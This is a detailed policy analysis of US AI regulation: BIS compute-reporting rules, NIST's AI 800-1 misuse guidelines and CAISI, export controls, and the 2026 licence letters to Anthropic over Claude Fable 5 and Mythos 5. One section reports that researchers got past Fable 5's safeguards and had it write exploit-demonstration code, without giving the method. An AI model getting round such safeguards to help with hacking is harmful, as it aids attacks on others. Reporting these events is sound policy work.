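The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule, arguing that it misused the Defense Production Act. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have removed much of the dispute over BIS's legal authority.

BIS could not have put every suggestion in the final rule, even if it had agreed with them all. Courts generally expect a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that the public could have foreseen the changes. BIS had asked for comments on reporting frequency, data security and thresholds, so it could have changed any of these. Chaudhry proposed a national registry of large groups of AI chips, with chipmakers reporting big purchases. This would have created duties for companies that the draft never mentioned,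 so BIS would probably have needed to propose it separately.

### The January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers

Commerce had already proposed a related rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021, and the AI reports came from section 4.2(c) of Biden's order. Commerce took comments for three months, until 29 April 2024. The consumer electronics industry's association discussed both orders in its comment (CTA, 2024).

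The proposed reporting rule put the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds in the text of the regulation, so BIS would normally have had to go through notice and comment again to change them. The cloud proposal would have let Commerce revise its technical conditions by interpretive rule, which is a statement of how an agency reads an existing regulation and can be issued without taking comments.

An interpretive rule is quicker to issue but easier to challenge, because it is not supposed to create new duties. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), the department had interpreted a regulation requiring structurally sound enclosures for dangerous animals to mean a fence at least eight feet high. A federal appeals court held that the department could not derive such a specific number by interpretation and should have used notice and comment. A company could make the same argument about the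 10^26 threshold. Commerce could reply that its regulation, unlike the one in *Hoctor*, expressly stated that technical conditions would follow.

In response to the proposal, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommended that BIS set a compute threshold for "large" models and adjust it over time (Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2024). It also warned that foreign cloud companies were outside BIS's jurisdiction, so a malicious customer could use one unless American allies adopted similar rules.

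Commerce had not finalised the cloud proposal when Biden left office, and it appears not to have done so since. Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction to collect AI training reports but left the 2021 order on identity checks in place.

In November 2024, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the September rule as proposed. BIS seems never to have formally withdrawn it.

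### What reviving the reporting rule would take

BIS could in principle finalise the old proposal, but a court would probably judge the result harshly. BIS based the proposal on an order that has since been revoked, and its estimate of who would have to report is more than two years old. A new proposal would be safer, and its drafter would need to do the following.

1. Cite only section 705 of the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 13603, and make sure that Congress has extended the act past 11 December 2026.
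2. Get the White House to agree that the rule fits current AI policy. Executive Order 14192 of January 2025 also tells agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. It exempts rules with a national security function, so the drafter should claim that exemption.
3. Count the companies again. Many more sites exceed the cluster threshold now than in 2024, so BIS would need new figures for hours and for the effect on small organisations.
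4. Show that the government does not already have the information, given what developers now share with CAISI voluntarily.
5. Repair the text. It needs a rule for adding up stages of training, a number format for measuring clusters, questions for cluster owners, a short form for unchanged activities and a secure way to submit reports. It should also state how BIS will change the thresholds.

White House review can take up to 90 days before the proposal and another 90 before the final rule. With the minimum 30 days for comments, the process can take seven months, not counting writing the draft and answering the comments. BIS could get a single round of responses much sooner by sending another survey under its existing regulations, as it did in January 2024.

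## How NIST writes technical guidance, and how it becomes binding

Executive Order 14110 required AI companies to base their red-team reports on NIST guidance. NIST's main document in response was AI 800-1, which advises developers on how to keep people from deliberately using powerful models to cause harm. NIST published drafts in July 2024 and January 2025 but has not finalised the document.

### The instruction and the first draft

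Section 4.1(a)(ii) of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines to help developers run red-team tests. The AI Safety Institute, the NIST office that later became CAISI, released its first draft on the deadline, 26 July 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), was 27 pages long, and MeriTalk reported that the public had until 9 September to comment.

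NIST therefore met the deadline with only a draft. On the same day, it issued final versions of three other AI documents, 88 days after publishing them as drafts. Two of those were companions to frameworks NIST had already written, which probably made them easier to finish. NIST had no earlier text of its own on model misuse to build on.

Both drafts are organised around seven objectives. In NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft, a developer should:

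1. identify how people might misuse the model;
2. plan how to manage that risk;
3. protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary;
4. measure the misuse risk of each deployment;
5. reduce the risk before deployment;
6. monitor for misuse and respond to it;
7. disclose how it manages the risk.

The guidelines apply to any model that meets the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, with no minimum training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was well under the 10^26 threshold for reporting, but the guidelines could still cover it if it performed well enough at dangerous tasks. NIST was also sceptical of compute, the measure that BIS was using. In the second draft, NIST accepts that more compute can improve a model's performance, but warns that compute has "limited precision and an uncertain relationship" to capabilities and misuse risks. NIST and BIS could tolerate this difference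 because the guidelines imposed no duties. If BIS had made them binding, it would have had to decide whether they applied only to companies above its threshold.

### What commenters asked for and what changed

SIIA objected that nobody could yet measure misuse risk well. It asked the institute to label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance explained how to carry it out. It also thought the draft treated dual-use models as more alike than they are.

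In ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for the guidelines to cover systems of several AI agents, where misuse of one can spread to the others. It also asked for a way to report misuse after a model's release, and for a distinction between risks that developers can predict and those that depend on how people use a model.

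The institute published its second draft on 15 January 2025, after hearing from more than 70 experts. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists among the main changes a new appendix on measuring misuse risk and two long ones that apply the guidelines to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks. The institute also adjusted the text for developers who release their models openly, and added advice for companies other than the developer, such as cloud providers and app stores.

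The second draft partly meets SIIA's request. A footnote acknowledges that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science, in which case the recommended practices may only help a developer make progress towards them. However, the draft does not separate established practices from aspirational ones. NIST's list of main changes does not include multi-agent systems.

The most important substantive change was a stronger emphasis on "marginal risk", the additional risk that a model creates beyond what people could already do without it. If a chemistry textbook already contains a recipe, a model that repeats it adds little risk. This approach sensibly avoids attributing existing dangers to new models, but the result depends on the baseline chosen. Suppose 5 per cent of amateurs can complete a dangerous task with a search engine, 10 per cent with last year's models and 15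 per cent with a new model. The new model adds ten percentage points compared with the search engine but only five compared with last year's models. A developer that always compared new models with the previous year's could report a small marginal risk every year while the total risk kept rising.

Groups with quite different aims were pleased with the revision. The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta to promote open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favoured strict rules, welcomed several changes that matched its earlier advice.

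Trump revoked the order five days after the second draft came out. NIST still took comments until 15 March 2025, the last event in the timeline from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. NIST (2026) still listed both versions as current drafts on 2 March 2026, and NIST had announced no final version by late November. NIST could finish the document without a new order, because the draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act, which took effect in 2021. But it would have to replace the revoked order's definition of a dual-use foundation model or adopt it as its own.

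### The usual path from request to revision

NIST completed the whole process for its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. The process took 18 months, from the first public request to the final text.

| Step | Purpose | AI Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Gives NIST the task | National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 |
| Request for information | Collects facts and opinions before NIST writes anything | July 2021 |
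| Workshop and concept paper | Tests the scope and structure | October and December 2021 |
| Drafts for comment | Let the public correct the actual text | March and August 2022 |
| Final version | Gives users a stable text to cite | January 2023 |
| Revision | Responds to new technology or new policy | Requested in the AI Action Plan, July 2025 |

NIST often changes the order or skips a step. On AI incidents, it held a workshop for more than 400 people in May 2026 and published the participants' views in November, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) It now plans to update its guidelines on responding to cyberattacks. For a cybersecurity guide on AI, NIST published a preliminary draft and then discussed it at a workshop in January 2026, two weeks before comments closed.

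NIST has much weaker legal duties in this process than BIS had under the similar notice-and-comment procedure. Non-binding guidance is exempt from that procedure, so NIST takes comments by choice and does not have to answer them. CAISI announced that it did not plan to publish the comments on its 2026 benchmarks draft, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whose advice changed the text.

### Why NIST hands its drafts to private bodies

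In the United States, companies, researchers and officials negotiate many technical standards within private organisations. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, which took effect in 1996, requires federal agencies to use these standards to carry out their policies. An agency may write its own standard if using the private one would be unlawful or impractical, but it must explain why to the White House budget office.

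That office's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, sets out how agencies should apply the law. It prefers "voluntary consensus standards", and a body that writes them must:

- be open to anyone with an interest;
- balance those interests so that no single group dominates;
- follow due process and allow appeals;
- reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after trying to resolve objections.

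CCIA and SIIA proposed that BIS count training compute with the method of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association. That method would not meet the circular's conditions of openness and balance, even if its mathematics were good. BIS could still have used it, but the circular would not have given it preference.

The circular also leaves policy decisions with the agencies. A standards body could settle whether repeated calculations count towards a model's training compute, but the Secretary could not be required to let it choose whether reporting starts at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, because that is a policy decision about who should report.

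Private standards bodies often take years to agree on a standard. In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed this up with "zero drafts", early texts that NIST prepares with public input and then submits to a standards body. The first topics included how to document AI models and datasets, and how to test AI systems. The standards body can rewrite or reject the draft, and it owns the finished standard.

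A zero draft gives a standards committee a text to start from, and people who can't afford to attend standards meetings can comment on it. But they lose this influence once the committee takes over. Members who pay to send staff to every meeting, mostly large companies, can then remove whatever they dislike.

### What CAISI has been told to do

CAISI is responsible for much of NIST's work on advanced models. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he gave it six tasks, which the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists. It was to:

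- be the industry's main contact in government for AI testing and research;
- evaluate national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, in unclassified work;
- lead evaluations of American and rival countries' AI systems;
- develop evaluation methods with other agencies;
- make voluntary agreements with AI companies;
- help NIST write guidelines and keep the United States dominant in international AI standards.

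None of these tasks involves defining which models companies must report. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for guidelines from NIST and CAISI that other federal agencies could use to evaluate AI systems themselves, and directed CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and official talking points, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework. Executive Order 14409 later gave NIST a consulting role in the government's voluntary review of new models.

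The Action Plan also called for better evaluations, and CAISI's main guidance has been about them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that software can score. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the evaluation's purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST also lists related publications on the statistics of evaluations (AI 800-3) and on monitoring models after release (AI 800-4).

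The statistical question would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to replace the compute threshold with a test score. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed under a research agreement with CAISI, has 600 questions. Its best-performing models answer about 67 per cent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). If the questions were a random sample of all similar ones, the margin of error would be:

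1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.038, or about 4 percentage points

A rule requiring reports on any model scoring above 65 per cent could not reliably classify such a model. Scale AI also keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also means a company could not check its own model before a reporting deadline.

DualChem tests how models respond to chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which compute cannot measure. Scale AI ran it on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a consultation on the closely related subject of how to measure uplift, the extra help that people get from a model. Comments are due by 22 February 2027. Uplift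 is much the same idea as the marginal risk in AI 800-1, so the new document covers part of the same subject under a different name and number.

CAISI also works on standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It started the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* invited responses to a request for information by 9 March and announced listening sessions starting in April. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary and intended to inform the industry's own standards.

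CAISI has also extended its testing agreements, which began with Anthropic and OpenAI, to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI also renegotiated the earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. These voluntary agreements give the government some of the information that BIS wanted from its reporting rule.

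### Its budget, leadership and legal footing

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a single training run at the 10^26 threshold would cost seven times CAISI's annual funding. The AP report calls the office tiny and mentions departures, but gives no staff number.

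The office has had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired that person within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In the autumn the office took its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

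Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence.

ABC News also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why. The first claim seems too broad, since NIST lists a 14 August assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and an October guide to handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. It makes more sense if it refers to test results for American companies' models, which the testing agreements do not require CAISI to publish.

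A Secretary of Commerce created CAISI inside NIST, and no statute establishes it, so the next Secretary could rename it, give it other work or close it. NIST has a statutory duty to work on AI standards, so that work could continue elsewhere in the agency if CAISI closed. In 2024 the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have established a similar centre by statute, but Congress did not pass it.

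### Four ways voluntary text becomes enforceable

An agency can write a regulation that requires people to follow a document by naming it, without reprinting it. This is called **incorporation by reference**, and it gives the document the same legal force as the rest of the regulation. The Director of the Federal Register must approve the incorporation, and the people affected must be able to get a copy of the document. NIST's publications are easy to get because they are free, but many private standards are sold.

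The approval covers only the edition that the regulation names. If NIST revises its text, the old edition stays binding until the agency amends the regulation, usually after another round of comments. This prevents NIST or a private committee from changing the law on its own, but it can hold companies to outdated guidance. BIS could have used incorporation in its reporting rule to specify how companies should test their models, but when it proposed the rule in September 2024, AI 800-1 was only a first draft.

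**Federal procurement.** The government can write a NIST document into its contracts, and a company that wants the contract has to comply. A company that falsely promises compliance risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's main buying agency, to support evaluations of AI models for USAi, a shared federal AI platform. Pillsbury (2026) expects the agent standards to influence procurement requirements similarly. Contract requirements don't apply to a developer that doesn't sell to the government, directly or through another company.

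**Mandatory federal standards.** Under section 11331 of Title 40 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce can make a NIST standard compulsory for federal agencies' computer systems, except national security systems. These compulsory standards are called Federal Information Processing Standards. In August 2024 the Secretary approved three for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The standards do not bind private companies directly, but a company selling encryption products to agencies has to meet them. The Secretary could use the same power to set tests for AI models that agencies run, but not to make a developer report a training run.

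**State laws** can reward companies for following federal guidance. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company accused of violating the state's AI rules has a defence if it discovered the violation itself and substantially complied with NIST's guide to generative AI or a similar framework. Ohio has offered a comparable defence in data-breach lawsuits since 2018, and SP 800-171 is one of the qualifying documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, and penalises false statements about following those frameworks. California could therefore hold a developer to a promise to follow a NIST guideline.

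### How SP 800-171 became a certification rule

NIST SP 800-171 went from voluntary guidance to an enforceable requirement over about ten years. It describes how companies should protect controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings of military equipment. The second revision has 110 requirements, including limiting system access to authorised users.

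| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2010 | President Barack Obama orders a single system for handling this information |
| November 2014 | NIST publishes the first draft of SP 800-171 |
| June 2015 | NIST publishes the final version |
| August 2015 | The Defense Department puts it into a contract clause through an interim rule |
| December 2017 | Deadline for contractors to implement it |
| November 2020 | Contractors have to score their own compliance and submit the result before winning new contracts |
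| May 2024 | NIST publishes a third revision; the department keeps contractors on the second |
| October 2024 | The department publishes the rule for its certification programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification |
| November 2025 | A second rule lets the department put certification requirements into contracts |
| November 2026 | Scheduled start of wider certification by outside assessors |

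NIST took only seven months to go from the first draft to the final text, and two months later the Defense Department began requiring contractors to comply with it. The department took much longer to check compliance. At first, contractors only had to promise to meet the requirements, and in 2019 the department's inspector general found that the contractors it had audited did not consistently meet them.

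Self-scoring had a similar weakness. In March 2025 the contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle False Claims Act allegations. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110, but an outside consultant later scored it at minus 142. Scores can fall below zero because each serious gap subtracts several points. The certification programme is meant to address this by having outside assessors check many of the contractors that handle the information.

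The May 2024 entry in the table shows the trouble with fixed editions. The original clause required whichever version was current when the department invited bids. Twelve days before NIST published its third revision, the department changed the clause to require the second, because otherwise contractors and assessors would have had to switch immediately. More than a year later, the department was still building its certification system around the second revision.

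As written, AI 800-1 could not become binding in the same way. An assessor can check whether a company limits access to authorised users, but the AI guidelines offer examples that developers may follow "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate". A company could therefore meet them in almost any way it liked. Before an agency could enforce them, someone would have to turn them into specific requirements with a method for checking each one. That would be hard for objectives like measuring misuse risk, where NIST acknowledges that the science is immature.

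### Whether the process deserves its critics

The complaint that NIST is slow is fair for AI. If the compute used for leading models grows fivefold a year, it grows about elevenfold in the 18 months that NIST spent on the Risk Management Framework. A compute threshold that was right in the request for information would be badly wrong in the final version. A method for counting compute would stay useful much longer, so NIST's process is better suited to developing the method than to setting the threshold. NIST officials are under pressure to speed up. Victoria Pillitteri of NIST said of the administration's priorities that "everything does have to move faster", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

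Faster drafting would not have helped SP 800-171 much, though. Most of the ten years went to deciding how to verify compliance and writing contract rules, which were the Defense Department's responsibility. AI 800-1 had two drafts within six months and then stopped for political reasons.

Critics also have reason to worry about industry influence. Developers have the models, most of the testing experience and the staff to attend meetings, and CAISI depends on their consent for access to the models. The Frontier Model Forum's bid to supply the counting method shows how easily expertise can give developers control over a rule. But officials can't write good technical guidance without that expertise, and the revision of AI 800-1 incorporated advice from safety advocates as well as developers. Companies are also more likely to adopt a standard they helped write. And if an international body accepts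 an American standard, that standard can apply in countries where Commerce has no power.

The case for consensus is therefore strongest for measurement methods. Developers, independent testers and chipmakers together know more than BIS about how to count operations or run a fair evaluation, and they would have to use the methods they agreed on. This reasoning does not extend to deciding who must report, because the companies affected have an interest in a high threshold.

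The political risk is harder to address. Since 2023 the office behind AI 800-1 has had three names, and its work has moved from managing misuse towards supporting AI adoption and tracking competition with China (NIST, March 2026). Its evaluation work has continued throughout, which suggests that a new administration can keep measurement more easily than advice about risk. SP 800-171 also survived three changes of president, probably because contracts and regulations already depended on it. By the time officials wanted to change the certification programme, thousands of companies had built their security around SP 800-171.

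Nobody yet knows how well voluntary AI standards work. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2025) proposes a way to find out. NIST approved the paper for release as a public draft in November 2024 but still had not published it when it appeared online in June 2025. A later NIST report on the same question also only sketches a possible approach.

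## Issuing binding controls without prior comment

BIS would need about seven months, plus drafting time, to turn a new reporting proposal into a binding rule. Under export control law, Commerce can impose a licence requirement, which is a heavier duty than reporting, on the day it issues a rule or sends a letter. It has used that law on AI models twice. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 or more operations. In June 2026, Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for two named models from the developer Anthropic, then withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

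### Why export control law is faster

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which set out what needs a licence and for which destinations. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations also treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

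50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts export controls from the usual rules on notice and comment and on lawsuits against agencies, except in some penalty proceedings. The president must still notify two congressional committees before changing the regulations and explain the proposed change. A letter to one company doesn't change the text of the regulations, so Commerce could argue that it doesn't have to notify the committees either.

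Penalties for violating export controls are also much heavier than those for refusing to answer an industrial survey. A wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. The maximum for refusing a survey under the Defense Production Act is a $10,000 fine and one year in prison.

The act has a separate procedure for new technologies, in section 4817. The president must lead an interagency process, with a notice and comment period, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Secretary then controls the technologies that the process identifies. The U.S. Code lets the Secretary use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Such a notice is called an is-informed letter.

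Court challenges claiming that Commerce has exceeded its powers have little chance of success. The leading example is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Commerce had put a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang on its Entity List because of forced labour. The list cuts foreign parties off from most American exports. The company objected that the act's provision on the list refers to threats such as weapons programmes and terrorism, not human rights.

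The court refused to suspend the listing, because the act also lets the Secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. To win, the company would have had to show that Commerce had plainly broken a clear and mandatory command in the statute. Borrowing an older description, the court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". It also doubted that showing Commerce had broken its own regulations would be enough.

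*Loper Bright* would have helped opponents of the reporting rule, but it is less useful against export controls. The Supreme Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act's rules for judicial review, and the export control act exempts Commerce from those rules. Moloney (2025) nevertheless worries that recent limits on agency power threaten BIS's authority, which relies heavily on broad terms like "national security". Moloney wants to protect that authority but accepts that BIS's listings often lack transparency and face little judicial review.

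### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which binds companies before the agency considers comments. According to the Government Accountability Office, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* gives a later deadline, a year after publication, for three paragraphs of security guidelines. The public could also comment until mid-May, so companies had to prepare for the rule while the comment period was still open. The Federal Register (2025) recorded 67 comments.

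The rule added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. No publicly known model had yet crossed that threshold.

The control applied to many foreign companies too. Under the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), weights trained abroad needed a licence if the data centre that produced them used controlled American chips. A Brazilian company that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to Argentina. Fine-tuning or compressing the model did not remove the control. Companies based in the United States or 18 close partner countries could receive weights without a licence if they kept them in a secure facility outside any country under an American arms embargo.

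BIS also warned cloud companies about foreign customers who trained models above the threshold on rented machines. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer about the duty to get one. These checks partly overlapped with the unfinished cloud reporting rule, but they depended on the customer's honesty and gave the government no regular reports.

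BIS did not control model weights that anyone could download, because export regulations generally exempt published information. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a licence achieves little if foreigners can already download something better. When the rule came out, the largest well-known open model, Llama 3.1 405B, was far below 10^26, so the threshold stayed at 10^26.

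The exemption for weaker closed models was sensible, but it made the threshold depend on other developers' decisions. If a Chinese company had released a stronger open model, American companies could have exported closed models of similar power without a licence. The exemption for published weights was harder to defend on security grounds, because a developer could avoid the control by letting anyone download its weights.

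Most public argument was about another part of the rule, its limits on chip exports. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that several prominent technology companies criticised these limits for holding back American business without fixing the security problem, while other AI companies supported the rule. Under the Trump administration, BIS called its own rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

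### A withdrawal by press release

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice in the Federal Register, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the regulations would remain unchanged until BIS published that notice.

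This left companies in an awkward position. One speaker quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) imagined having to convince someone, years later, that a website had excused companies from a published regulation. Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said some companies had heard they could still use the rule's new licence exceptions, although BIS had promised to abolish the rule.

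BIS did not publish a rescission in 2025, and in March 2026 it withdrew its first attempt from White House review. In May, GAO decided that the 2025 announcement was itself a rule, reasoning that a blanket decision not to enforce a regulation suspends its licensing and reporting requirements in practice, as Pillsbury explains. So although export control law exempts Commerce from notice and comment, Commerce must still send new rules to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. The control on model weights did not end until November 2026, 18 months after the announcement, when BIS published the interim final rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

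The delay affected Commerce's options in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it unlikely that Commerce could have classified Anthropic's models under an existing control number, because BIS had rescinded the rule in 2025. But entry 4E091 was still in the regulations. Commerce could have announced that it would start enforcing the entry, which had a published threshold and applied to every developer. Enforcement would have restricted transfers of the weights, but probably not ordinary use of the models over the internet.

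### The letters to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners and released Fable 5 to the public, adding safeguards to Fable 5 that were meant to stop people using it for hacking.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving it to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, as it announced that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend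 access to Fable 5* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first was section 4817, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" but gave no evidence that such users were seeking the models.

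The evidence, which emerged later, was that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the result enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

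Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. These results greatly weaken the case for concern about the specific method Amazon reported, but they do not rule out that someone might find a better method and reach hacking abilities that weaker models lack.

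BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing in July that the letter had gone out without interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy help review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to issue an is-informed letter. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was CAISI's job. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had examined both the original and the improved safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see what technical finding justified the original order.

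On 26 June Lutnick loosened the control, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to the organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American institutions were listed. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick also noted in the letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models, but did not explain what these were. He reserved the right to change the list of partners at any time.

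He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity.

Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also said it had promised the government earlier access to some future models. Neither side published a test that a model had to pass, so the promised "protocols and standards" were still to be written.

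### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export controls apply to exports, and most people use Fable 5 by sending text to Anthropic's computers and receiving text back. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have wanted to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

The government's case is easiest to make for the weights. They are technology that someone could copy and take abroad, so showing them to a foreign employee could well be a deemed export. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have left the public service running. It would have affected some of Anthropic's researchers, possibly including people the company needed to fix the safeguards.

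A model's answers are harder to classify. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Some hacking tools are controlled items, so an answer that explains how to build one might itself be controlled technology. This argument could justify requiring a licence for some answers, but not easily for a recipe or a translation. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify any controlled item that the models helped people make.

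The letter restricted all access, so the government would have needed to defend the broadest theory. Its best argument is based on distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using to copy its models' abilities. If enough access lets a foreign company reproduce much of a model, access starts to resemble transferring the technology. The government could add that a user in a friendly country can pass answers on to anyone, which would explain why a fear about Chinese and Russian intelligence led to a worldwide control.

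Critics mainly answer that BIS had long taken the opposite view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. The essay also compares distillation to working out a program's original source code from its object code, the form that computers run. Both are laborious ways to recover something the user never received. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code this way, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

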